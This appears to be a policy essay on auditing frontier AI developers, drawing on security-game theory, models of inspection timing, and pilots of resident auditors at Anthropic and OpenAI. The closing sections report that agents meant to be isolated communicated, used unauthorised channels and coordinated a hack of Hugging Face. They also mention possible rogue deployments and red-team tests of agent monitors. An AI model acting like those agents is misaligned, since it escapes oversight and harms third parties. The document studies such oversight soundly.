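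A third program, GUARDS, was meant for the more than 400 airports that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) protects. An attacker who knows that officers screen passengers but rarely patrol the perimeter can climb the fence, so the program had to consider methods of attack as well as places. In *GUARDS*, Pita, Tambe and colleagues considered it impractical to list every threat at every airport, so their program generates threats that get around different combinations of security measures and lowers the attacker's payoff for each measure avoided. When they wrote, the TSA was testing GUARDS at one undisclosed airport.

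### What the evaluations could show

Police recorded 30 drug offences at the checkpoints in 2008, after they started using ARMOR, compared with 4 in a period of more than 15 months before. But by then they also had a larger security budget and ran several checkpoints at once, so ARMOR may explain only part of the increase.

Finding more contraband also doesn't show that less got through. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) point out in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* that nobody knows how many weapons passed the checkpoints. They consider deterrence generally impossible to measure directly, since that would mean counting attacks that never happened. Switching ARMOR on and off to compare results would have been impractical and possibly unethical. Jain and colleagues add that attackers would respond differently to a policy that kept changing than to a settled one.

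The clearest results come from simulations. With payoffs from the airport's own models, three dog teams scheduled with ARMOR's odds scored 1.11 on average, while six scheduled with equal odds scored −1.47. These scores assume that the experts' payoffs are right and that attackers choose perfectly. The researchers tested the second assumption by paying volunteers to play a game about stealing pirates' gold. ARMOR's odds beat equal odds in every version, including versions where the players could not observe the defence.

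Specialists in security games rate the field's record highly. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) counts the deployed systems among the most successful applications of game theory, and *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) credits security games with saving the US government over $100 million. Neither claim shows that the systems prevented attacks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Aviation Security* (2017) that the TSA had no data on the effectiveness of the air marshals. The airport experience is good evidence that a security force can run a weighted lottery every day, but much weaker evidence about how many attacks such a lottery stops.

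### When the developer doesn't know the odds

ARMOR assumes that attackers know the odds. If they don't, the defender loses the advantage of open commitment, and the natural solution is a Nash equilibrium, which can require different odds. An auditor who isn't sure whether a developer has learned its audit policy may therefore not know which odds to use.

In many cases the auditor doesn't have to choose between a Stackelberg strategy and a Nash strategy. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) proves that the defender's Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash equilibrium strategy if a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. Los Angeles meets this condition because each checkpoint or dog team covers one place. An auditor who can test any risk area by itself would also meet it.

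Air marshals don't meet the condition, because they have to fly complete tours that bring them home. In one of the paper's examples, a defender has to cover two targets together. If the attacker can see the odds, the defender does best to cover the pair only half the time, because this draws the attack to the less harmful target. If the attacker can't see the odds, holding back achieves nothing, so the defender covers the pair every time. In the randomly generated games that Korzhyk and colleagues tested, whether the attacker could see the odds rarely mattered when the attacker could hit only one target. It mattered much more often when the attacker could hit several.

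A developer can easily neglect several areas at once, which also affects the three-area example. Without a penalty, a developer that neglects all three areas gains 6 under the weighted odds and 7.33 under equal odds, but only 5 if the auditor always tests cybersecurity. The fixed test is then best because it always removes the largest gain. The penalty of 7 makes random testing worthwhile again, because neglect becomes unprofitable in each area and therefore in all three together.

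### From airports to AI developers

Kim and colleagues propose using security games to divide scarce reviewers among domains such as coding, medicine and law. The opponent in the game could be a person who exploits thinly monitored domains, or it could represent uncertainty about where a model will fail. They consider it cautious to assume that the attacker sees the defender's policy, because a policy that works despite a partial leak should also work when less leaks out. Their paper is a research agenda, and they have not yet tried the method on an AI audit.

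Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, model a developer that moves its safety work to wherever the auditor looks hardest. The auditor decides how to divide its capacity for follow-up investigations and how accurately to measure each kind of harm, within a limit that protects the privacy of people in the data. In their example, three harms start out equal in size, but society cares three times as much about one of them. The developer reduces each harm by about 16% when the auditor treats all three alike. If the auditor instead concentrates on the harm society cares about most, the developer reduces that one by 31% and the others by only 5%.

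Total harm falls from 4.19 to 3.97 when weighted by how much society cares, but rises from 2.51 to 2.59 without the weights. The auditor has accepted more harm overall in exchange for less of the kind it considers worst, which is worthwhile only if its weights are right. The auditor here divides its attention rather than setting the odds of a check, but a developer that knows those odds has the same reason to move its effort.

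An auditor who sets odds also has to estimate how much the developer gains by neglecting each area. Suppose that in the three-area example the developer gains 5 by neglecting persuasion, but the auditor estimates 2. The best odds under that estimate never test persuasion, so the auditor loses 5, whereas equal odds would have limited the loss to 4. An auditor who is unsure of the developer's gains should therefore give every area some chance of a test.

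Security professionals find such estimates hard too. The designers of GUARDS warn that officials may rate a successful attack at −10 for themselves and 10 for the attacker in every area, which leaves the software no basis for prioritizing one area over another. GAO (2016) recommended that the air marshals systematically assign values to risks when deciding how to cover domestic flights, and GAO later recorded that they had. Small errors may not matter much. When Taylor and colleagues quadrupled the police's penalty for a successful attack, ARMOR's strategies barely changed, though the researchers caution that other changes in the payoffs could alter a schedule completely.

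Random scope is a poor substitute for better tests. If a test detects neglect only half the time and there is no penalty, the best policy in the three-area example is to test cybersecurity on every visit, which gives a loss of 3. Moving any of those tests to biology would make cybersecurity more tempting to neglect. With these weaker tests, the penalty needed to deter neglect in all three areas rises from about 7 to about 18.

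Nobody has a complete list of the ways a frontier model could be dangerous, whereas airport police can list every road into the airport. A risk area missing from the auditor's list has no chance of being tested, however the auditor weights the rest. Kim and colleagues also note that some tasks, such as those that involve a model using software tools, have several parts and don't fit neatly into a list of separate targets. An auditor could follow GUARDS in asking, for each set of planned tests, what a developer could neglect and still pass, and then reserve some time to test for those gaps.

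Airport police also make far more random draws than an AI auditor would. ARMOR sets up a new game for each time slot on each day, so the checkpoint locations soon reflect the odds. With one check a year at odds of 2/3, 1/3 and 0, biology, at 1/3, has a 13% chance of going untested for five years, and a developer could release many generations of models in that time. The developer also can't learn the odds from so few checks, so the auditor would have to publish them to get the full deterrent effect.

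One remedy is for the auditor to run quick automated tests in every area at every check and use the random draw only to decide which areas get the slower expert red-teaming.

The theory of audits still has gaps that matter for frontier AI. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives optimal audit policies but leaves open how to extend its guarantees to a finite number of audited parties and to noisy or partial verification. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and auditors test their models with imperfect tools.

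The greatest difference from an airport may be that an attacker can't move a police checkpoint, while a developer controls the auditor's access to the model, records and staff. Burnat and Davidson exclude this problem by assuming that a regulator or trusted service runs the measurements or can at least verify them, and they state that their method doesn't cover a developer that controls the channel. In the three-area example without penalties, suppose the developer can block half of all cybersecurity tests by citing trade secrets. Real coverage of cybersecurity then falls from 2/3 to 1/3, and the gain from neglecting it doubles from 2 to 4, which is as bad for the auditor as equal odds. An auditor therefore needs guaranteed access to all areas before choosing among them at random.

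## The case for announced and standard checks

In the weekly examples of random timing, the auditor had enough checks to make carelessness unprofitable all year. An auditor with fewer checks may do better by telling the developer something about their timing. Economists have also found reasons to announce checks even when money isn't short, and companies that face tests appeal to fairness.

### When the budget is too small to deter everywhere

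Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares school exams to police patrols against speeding. If police spread a few patrol cars over every road, the risk of getting caught on any one road may be too low to slow anyone down. If they announce which roads they will watch, drivers will at least slow down there.

The developer in the weekly example takes care only if the chance of a check exceeds 25%. Suppose the auditor can run 7.8 checks a year, an average chance of 15% per week. If the chance is the same every week, the developer expects to gain 1 − 0.15 × 0.8 × 5 = 0.4 from each week of cutting corners, so it cuts corners all year.

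If the auditor announces that all its checks will fall within 31 particular weeks and secretly draws the dates from those weeks, the chance of a check in each of them rises to just over 25%. The developer then takes care in those 31 weeks and cuts corners in the other 21. More generally, if the budget allows an average weekly chance of *b* and deterrence requires a chance of *x*, the auditor can deter carelessness in a fraction *b*/*x* of the weeks, which is 60% here.

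If, as before, each check costs 1 unit and each uncaught careless week costs 10, spreading the checks evenly costs the auditor about 465 units a year, and concentrating them costs about 218.

The auditor gains nothing by also announcing the exact dates, because the developer would then take care in only about eight weeks. Lazear's argument supports telling the developer which weeks are at risk of a check, while keeping just enough secrecy to deter carelessness in as many of those weeks as possible.

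The same reasoning applies to the content of a test. Lazear concludes that incentives should be concentrated on people who find the required action difficult, so students who find learning hard should be told exactly what an exam requires. A student who can master only two chapters out of ten may give up if any of the ten could be tested.

In the example with three risk areas, a penalty of 7 let one random test per check deter neglect in every area. With a penalty of 4, the auditor would need to test cybersecurity 60% of the time, biology 43% and persuasion 33%, which adds up to more than one test per check. If the auditor scales all three probabilities down in proportion, the developer neglects every area and the auditor loses 6.9 on average. The auditor does better by announcing probabilities of slightly more than 60% for cybersecurity and 33% for persuasion, and giving biology the remaining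 few percent. The developer then neglects only biology, and the auditor loses about 2.8.

People who favour random checks can object that a developer may be able to reschedule its risky work. If it wants to run an unmonitored model for 21 weeks of the year, it can use the 21 weeks without checks, and the announcement will have prevented nothing. The auditor could make this harder by randomly choosing the weeks when checks are likely and announcing them at short notice. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that announced bursts of heavy policing at random times can be part of the best strategy for police who want to minimise crime.

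A larger penalty could also remove the problem. With a 15% weekly chance of a check, the developer would take care all year if the penalty for being caught were more than 7.33, compared with 4 in the example. A legislature may find it cheaper to raise a fine than to pay for five more checks a year.

Finally, the auditor may not know whether the threshold is, say, 10% or 25%. Spreading the checks evenly deters carelessness in all 52 weeks if the threshold is 10% but in none if it is 25%, while concentrating them deters it in 31 weeks either way. Spreading them evenly therefore gives more careful weeks on average if the auditor thinks the threshold is more than 60% likely to be 10%.

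### Checking to learn and checking to deter

Besides influencing a developer, an auditor may want to know how safe the developer is. A regulator deciding whether a model can go on sale needs this information even if the developer is doing its best. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, study a regulator with both aims.

In their model, a firm's quality is either high or low and changes at random over time. For a developer, high quality could mean that its safeguards are sound. The firm privately chooses its effort *a*, which has a maximum below 1. Low quality becomes high at a rate of *λa* per year, and high quality becomes low at a rate of *λ*(1 − *a*), so even a firm making the maximum effort sometimes falls to low quality. The firm faces no fines, but its income is proportional to its reputation, which is the public's estimate of the chance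 that its quality is high. Each check reveals the true quality to everyone.

Effort pays only if its effect lasts until the next check. Working harder for a short time makes high quality more likely, but quality may change again before anyone looks, and the firm values later income less than present income. If *r* is the interest rate, *k* the cost of effort and *T* the time until the next check, the firm makes full effort when

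E[*e*^(−(*r* + *λ*)*T*)] ≥ *k*(*r* + *λ*)/*λ*.

The left side is the average of a number that is 1 if the check comes immediately and falls towards 0 the later it comes. The condition has to hold at every moment, given what the firm knows about the next check.

If *λ* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.05 per year, and *k* = 0.57, the right side is 0.6. A fixed schedule then satisfies the condition if the gap between checks is at most 0.51 years, or about six months. With a longer gap, the firm would slack off after each check and start working again as the next one approached. With a six-month gap, the incentive is just sufficient on the day after a check and grows as the next one approaches, so it is stronger than necessary for most of the period.

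A constant hazard rate removes this excess. The firm makes full effort if checks arrive at random an average of 1.5 times per year, whereas the fixed schedule requires 1.96 checks per year. Varas and colleagues prove that a constant hazard rate is the cheapest policy if the regulator cares only about effort.

If effort isn't a problem and the regulator only wants to learn, the best policy is to check at fixed intervals instead of random ones, with enough time between checks for the regulator to become uncertain again. Suppose a regulator gains 1 by approving a sound product, loses 1 by approving an unsound one, and gets 0 by refusing approval. A check is worth 0.5 if the regulator thinks the product has a 50% chance of being sound, but only 0.05 if it is already 95% sure. Random dates waste some checks by placing them soon after the last one, when the regulator already knows the answer.

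A regulator that wants both effort and information may do best with a mix of predictable and random timing. Each check is followed by a quiet period with no checks. When the quiet period ends, there is some chance of an immediate check. If none comes, the next check arrives at a constant hazard rate. The table applies this schedule to the example, with a three-month quiet period.

| Policy | Quiet period | Chance of a check when it ends | Rate of checks afterwards | Average checks per year |
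|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | None | 1.5 per year | 1.50 |
| Mixed | 3 months | 43% | 1.5 per year | 1.58 |
| Fixed | 6.1 months | 100% | – | 1.96 |

The 43% chance makes up for the safe months. Without it, a firm that had just passed a check would have too little reason to make an effort. In this example, the quiet period adds only about 5% to the number of checks, so the regulator can avoid pointless repeat visits with little loss of deterrence per check.

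Varas and colleagues suggest that a regulator with many firms keep two lists. Recently inspected firms stay on the first list for a set time, during which they are not inspected. The regulator then inspects some of them immediately and moves the rest to the second list, from which it picks firms at random regardless of how long they have waited. The period without inspections can also depend on the last result. English school inspectors, for example, have returned to inadequate schools after two years and to outstanding ones after five.

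Lazear favours announcing checks when monitoring is expensive, whereas Varas and colleagues find that, for a regulator that values information, random timing is better when checks are expensive and a fixed schedule is better when they are cheap. The advice seems opposite because their regulator must secure full effort all the time, whatever it costs, while Lazear's police can't afford to secure full compliance and have to choose where to give up on it. If checks are cheap, the regulator will check often enough for its own information to keep the firm working, so a fixed schedule works. If they are expensive, it needs random timing to get as much effort as possible from each one.

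Fixed dates also make it easier to hold the auditor to its promise, since anyone can see whether it came on the announced day. Varas and colleagues note that a regulator with many firms could commit to random checks by inspecting a set fraction of the firms in each period. That commitment would be much less precise for frontier AI because there are only a handful of developers.

They expect fixed reviews to suit safety inspections where finding a hazard early matters most, and cite American aviation rules that require certain aircraft inspections after every 400 to 600 flight hours. Airlines have their own strong reasons to keep planes in the air and may not know about a crack until someone looks.

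An advocate of random checks would answer that an announced check may also be a bad way to learn about a developer. In this model a check always reveals the true quality, so a firm can improve its result only by improving that quality. Suppose instead that half of developers are careless, that careful ones always pass, and that careless ones pass 80% of announced checks, because they can tidy up beforehand, but only 20% of surprise ones. The chance that a developer is careful is then 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), or 56%, after it passes an announced check, and 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83%, after it passes a surprise one. An auditor that wants information should then prefer a surprise check, even if it has no interest in deterrence.

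### Breakthroughs, breakdowns and lasting evidence

Ball and Knoepfle (2023), in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, relate the best timing to the kind of work the inspected party does. In their model, a project ends in either a breakthrough, such as a discovery, or a breakdown, such as a disaster. In the terms used here, breakthroughs arrive at a rate of *G* per year while the developer works properly, and breakdowns arrive at a rate of *B* per year while it shirks. The developer earns money for as long as the project lasts, and would shirk if nobody checked. A developer that fails a check loses the project and all future earnings from it. The auditor wants the cheapest policy that keeps the developer working.

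Unlike in the weekly games, shirking in the simplest version always leaves permanent evidence, and every check detects it. A developer that shirks the day after a check will fail the next one, even if it doesn't shirk again before then.

Surprise has no advantage if *G* and *B* are both zero. A developer that has shirked can only hope that the next check comes late, because it earns money until then and a distant loss matters less to it than an immediate one. The auditor also prefers to pay for a check later. If both have the same interest rate, delay reduces the present value of the auditor's cost and of the developer's loss by the same proportion. A well-chosen fixed interval therefore deters shirking at the same cost as random checks with a constant hazard rate. Ball and Knoepfle conclude that random checks had a strict advantage in earlier work because of a particular assumption about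 what inspections reveal.

Breakthroughs and breakdowns matter because they can end the project before a check happens. Suppose an immediate check costs the auditor 1, and let *D* be the present cost of a check planned for a later date. *D* is lower when the interest rate is higher and when a properly run project is more likely to have ended by that date. The auditor could commit to a fixed date when *D* is 0.5, or toss a coin to choose between an early date when *D* is 0.9 and a late one when it is 0.1. Both plans cost 0.5 on average.

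Suppose the developer's work mainly prevents disasters. A developer that shirks may well have ruined the project before a late check arrives, so late checks do little to deter it. If it discounts the future at twice the auditor's rate, a check that costs the auditor *D* has a deterrent weight of *D*². The certain date has a weight of 0.5² = 0.25, while the coin toss has an average weight of (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. Random timing deters more for the same average cost because some checks come early.

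If the work mainly produces breakthroughs, shirking makes the project last longer. A shirking developer therefore expects to still be working on it when a late check comes, which makes the developer more patient than the auditor. If the developer discounts at half the auditor's rate, the deterrent weight is √*D*, which is 0.71 for the fixed date and 0.63 for the coin toss, so the fixed date is better in this case.

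The coin toss would fail in practice because a developer that was not checked on the early date would know that no check was coming for a long time. The best random policy keeps the hazard rate constant, so the developer never has that assurance. Ball and Knoepfle prove that this policy is cheapest when *B* is larger than *G*, and that equal intervals are cheapest when *G* is larger.

The table shows how much this matters in an example with a 20% interest rate. Without checks, the developer would value shirking forever at 2 and working forever at 1. Each check costs 1, and the last two columns give the total present cost of all future checks.

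| Effect of the developer's work | Fixed gap | Average random gap | Cost, fixed | Cost, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (*G* = *B* = 0) | 3.5 years | 5 years | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prevents breakdowns (*B* = 0.2, *G* = 0) | 1.7 years | 2.5 years | 2.41 | 2.00 |
| Brings breakthroughs (*G* = 0.2, *B* = 0) | 3.5 years | 5 years | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Random checks save 17% of the cost when the work prevents breakdowns, and add 50% when it brings breakthroughs.

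Ball and Knoepfle then assume that shirking only sometimes leaves evidence, so a developer that has shirked for longer is more likely to fail a check. A second check soon after the first would find little new evidence, which favours spacing checks apart. Fixed intervals remain best for breakthrough work, and they also become best for work that prevents breakdowns, unless shirking makes breakdowns a good deal more likely. If it does, the best policy has the same form as the mixed policy of Varas and colleagues: a quiet period, a positive chance of a check when it ends, and a constant hazard rate after that.

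In the second row of the table, suppose that shirking takes six months on average to leave any evidence. A constant hazard rate starting right after each check now costs 3.00, compared with 2.49 for a fixed schedule. The best policy has a quiet period of about 14 months, then a 60% chance of a check, and after that an average of 0.6 checks per year. It costs 2.42, so its advantage over a fixed schedule shrinks from 17% to 3%.

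In another variation of the model, evidence of shirking disappears when the developer goes back to working properly. If this happens quickly, a developer that knows the date of a check can shirk for most of the period and recover just before it. Ball and Knoepfle find that random checks are best in this case. The theory's recommendation therefore depends heavily on how long evidence lasts, which an auditor can investigate and may be able to change.

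### Fair warning and useful preparation

A company can't work towards a standard it doesn't know. If a regulator can fine a developer or delay a release because of a test result, the developer has a reasonable claim to know what the test measures and to dispute mistakes. Public standards can also help developers choose more useful safety work. If a developer knows that auditors will look for a named person responsible for each alarm, it can appoint those people now instead of guessing and perhaps spending the money on something less useful.

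American banks have argued for announced and standard checks in the Federal Reserve's annual stress test. The Fed, the US central bank, uses its own mathematical models to estimate how much each large bank would lose in an imagined recession. The results help determine how much capital the bank must hold to absorb losses, so an error in a model can be expensive.

In December 2024, business groups sued the Fed. According to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*, they claimed that the lack of transparency in its stress test framework violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules. In a statement reprinted in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*, the groups also argued that secret, flawed models caused unnecessary swings in capital requirements and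 made credit more expensive.

In October 2025, the Fed published its stress test models and its proposed scenarios for the 2026 test, and asked for comments on both. The final scenarios, set in February 2026, were substantially similar to the proposed ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026). Banks had therefore seen something close to the final scenarios more than three months earlier. The Fed mostly kept its 2025 models for the 2026 test while it reviewed the comments, and left capital requirements from the stress tests unchanged until 2027.

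The Fed's board voted six to one on September 30, 2026, to make the new approach permanent (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). According to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the Fed will invite public comment every year on the scenarios and on any major changes to the models. From 2028 it will also average each bank's results over two years. The Fed expects the changes to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing the overall level.

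Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the rules, warned that they would significantly weaken the test and make banks less resilient. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the think tank Better Markets, thinks the Fed should stop relying on the test to set capital requirements and instead use it flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

Disclosure could weaken a test. Suppose the Fed's model predicts a 4% loss on one type of loan that would really lose 8%, and correctly predicts a 6% loss on another. A bank that knows this can move $10 billion from the second type to the first. This lowers its predicted loss by $200 million and raises its real loss in a recession by the same amount.

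Public comment might correct the 4% figure. But a bank has more reason to report errors that make it look weak than errors that make it look strong, so the corrections may be biased in banks' favor unless independent experts also study the models.

The new rules include a partial defence against banks arranging their holdings to survive one particular market shock. Banks with large trading businesses will face two hypothetical shocks, and the larger loss will count, according to 鲍. A bank prepared for one shock could still do badly in the other. AI auditors could similarly give a model several versions of a test and count the worst result.

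All the large banks passed the 2026 test and then paid out record sums to shareholders. This can't settle the argument over disclosure, because truly strong banks would also have passed, and the Fed had not yet adopted its final rules.

Disclosing the exact test would probably do more damage in frontier AI than in banking. A bank that knows the model used to test it has to buy and sell real assets to exploit that knowledge, and other investors may charge it for doing so. A developer that knows the questions in a safety test can train its AI model on them at little cost.

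Fairness doesn't require that much disclosure, however. Drivers know the speed limit without knowing where the police are. An auditor can similarly publish the standard, the grading method and a few sample questions, while keeping the actual questions and dates secret. The developer can still appeal a result once the auditor has retired the questions. Varas and colleagues mention an existing compromise in the inspection of accounting firms. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects each firm every year or every three years, depending on its size, but examines a random sample of the firm's past audits. The firm knows roughly when the inspectors will come and what standards its work must meet, but not which audits they will examine.

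### Matching the check to the safety work

Different parts of a developer's safety work suit different kinds of inspection. When auditors measure what a new model can do, they mostly want information that the developer may not have either, and the model's abilities will not change unless someone retrains it. An announced test before release is therefore sensible, as long as the questions are secret. A surprise visit in the middle of training might produce a result that is out of date by the time the model is released.

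Inventing a better safeguard is closer to breakthrough work. If a team has promised a new system for detecting misuse by March, an auditor who turns up unannounced in January learns mainly that it isn't finished. A fixed review in March gives the team a deadline and lets the auditor check whether the team met it.

Random checks may have little advantage even for tasks that prevent breakdowns, such as reviewing alarms, limiting access to models and keeping monitors switched on. The advantage that Ball and Knoepfle find comes from the chance that a shirking developer's project will end before the check, and real accidents may be too rare or too mild to end many projects. OpenAI, for example, continued to develop models after its own broke into Hugging Face's systems. If *B* in the table were 0.01 instead of 0.2, meaning one project-ending disaster per century of carelessness, random timing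 would save less than 2% of the cost of checks.

The stronger reason to check this routine work at random is that neglect may leave no lasting evidence. If it leaves none, the weekly games fit the situation better than Ball and Knoepfle's baseline does.

An announced audit can reveal earlier neglect if the auditor requires records that the developer can't alter. For example, if every alarm automatically creates a permanent entry showing who opened it, when and for how long, an audit in December can show that staff neglected alarms in March. Such records could replace some surprise visits, but they would have to capture the quality of the work, because an employee can open an alarm, leave it on the screen for five minutes and close it without reading it.

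How long evidence is kept also limits how long a quiet period can safely be. In both models that recommend a quiet period, misconduct during it can still affect the result of the next check. But if a developer keeps its monitoring logs for only 90 days, a six-month quiet period means that the logs for at least three of those months will be gone by the next check.

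## The case for permanent auditors and event-triggered checks

An auditor who works inside the developer all year has no arrival date to keep secret. Supporters of permanent auditors therefore think the choice between random and fixed dates matters mainly when auditors only visit.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that auditors stay in place continuously, publish detailed reports at least once a quarter, and open a targeted investigation after a serious incident or a major change in the developer's systems.

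### Why stay all year

Proponents' main argument is that audit findings go out of date. Developers keep deploying new models internally, giving them more tools and changing how they monitor them. If a risky change can come at any time and auditors visit once a quarter, about six and a half weeks will pass on average before an outsider can see it.

Checks tied to a release also miss what happens before it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside the leading companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. A model that a company never releases could start one too.

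A resident team has to learn the developer's systems only once. It already has its contracts and passes when an incident happens, and it can check later whether the fix for an old problem still works. Charnock and colleagues want auditors to have the same access to systems, staff and documents as the company's own risk assessors, and want the company to explain any refusal.

The quarterly reports would match the default schedule in SB 53, a California law under which developers send state officials summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal AI use. A publication date gives the developer a deadline to prepare for, but resident auditors would see the preparations.

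If continuous assessment isn't yet feasible, Charnock and colleagues accept periodic reviews with no fixed end date, plus extra reviews after triggering events. They see this as an interim step toward permanent auditors and expect it to give much less assurance. They don't recommend spot checks. They agree that spot checks can show a company's normal working conditions, but think developers may not volunteer for them, partly because of the practical burden. They also expect little benefit where a developer couldn't easily change what is being reviewed before a scheduled visit.

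That leaves a gap in the interim plan, because the developer knows the dates of the periodic reviews and is usually the first to know about a triggering event. With four announced one-week reviews a year, the developer could use the other 48 weeks to neglect any work that leaves no lasting evidence. An auditor who can't stay all year therefore has good reason to add some random visits to check this kind of work.

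### What the two pilots could examine

In the March 2026 pilot at Anthropic, one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the company's agent monitoring. The pilot produced a 26-page report for Anthropic, and only some METR staff received a redacted version. METR's public account (2026) says the exercise found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched, but none that severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model.

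Charnock and colleagues cite METR's view that one of the flaws would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is good evidence that inside access helps auditors find flaws, though three weeks is too short to tell whether it would keep producing findings over a year. METR's public account also doesn't describe a formal procedure for escalating a problem that Anthropic declined to fix.

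The second pilot was the investigation at OpenAI after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days on site between July 29 and August 16, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had communicated and coordinated the attack.

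OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, mainly about what the agents did and why. The investigation didn't cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its plans for repairs or the later compromise of its own systems. The investigators couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either. They also had to request infrastructure data instead of retrieving it themselves.

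The investigators began with about 285 transcripts of agents' work that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out limitations in the data, OpenAI eventually gave them a broader set of 1,196. On the third visit, they discovered that a term they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, they would have missed both the extra data and this correction.

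Most of the transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. The agents made mistakes that people sometimes took a while to notice. OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the investigators' report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators had not seen that account beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

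### What the chief executives promised

After these pilots, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators with ongoing access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues describe only Amodei as committing to an ongoing arrangement.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started receiving this access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

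*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives more of the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

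One METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents for misaligned behaviour. METR published an account of the exercise on October 22. The exercise was closer in design to the March pilot at Anthropic than to a permanent presence.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The longest of these assessments so far dealt with how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work from August 12 to October 29. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

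METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not surprise it. The auditors mainly needed time and access for this work. A surprise visit would probably have added little, because a company can't easily rearrange two years of benchmark results in the week before an audit.

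Readers outside the company got much less. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

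For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories announced in October. The work began two months before that announcement, so it may have followed older terms. Either way, the public has to trust METR on a large part of the argument. Charnock and colleagues want developers to have only narrow redaction rights, so that they can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

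### Resident inspectors in other industries

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners in the largest banks. Charnock and colleagues describe three American examples. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps staff continuously on site at institutions with assets above $500 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. In meat production, nobody may slaughter or dress an animal for human food unless a federal inspector is present.

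The meat rule comes closest to removing the timing problem, because slaughter has to stop when the inspector leaves. Reactors, banks and AI developers keep operating while their inspectors are asleep or busy with something else. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that led to the Hugging Face attack. The three investigators later needed six days and a great deal of help from AI to study about 1,300 transcripts. A few resident auditors could easily have been looking at something else during the attack.

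The inspectors in these industries also have legal authority. METR works at Anthropic by agreement with the company and has no comparable power to stop Anthropic's work. Charnock and colleagues propose that auditors take serious findings to a senior safety employee first, then to the board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases to a government agency. They admit that this last step may be hard to arrange while assessments remain voluntary.

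### Triggers that the developer controls

A resident team still needs triggers for interrupting its routine work. Besides capability gains and wider agent permissions, Charnock and colleagues suggest changes in monitoring and failures of safety controls as triggers, since either could invalidate an earlier assessment.

Even an honest developer may not notice such an event. Fortune reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face, and Anthropic has disclosed that it initially missed incidents during its own cybersecurity tests. A trigger can also come too late to prevent harm. OpenAI has said its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, but the outside investigators arrived only at the end of July, after the attack.

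A company and its auditor may also disagree about whether a trigger has occurred. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR reached this view with a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data. An outside auditor waiting for Anthropic to announce that a model had crossed the threshold would have had much less evidence.

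A dishonest developer has a further reason to stay silent. Suppose a triggered review would cost it *c* in staff time and delays, and it would pay an additional penalty *F* if an auditor found that it had hidden the event. If the chance of discovery is *q*, hiding the event costs an average of *q*(*c* + *F*), while reporting it costs *c*. The developer does better to report when

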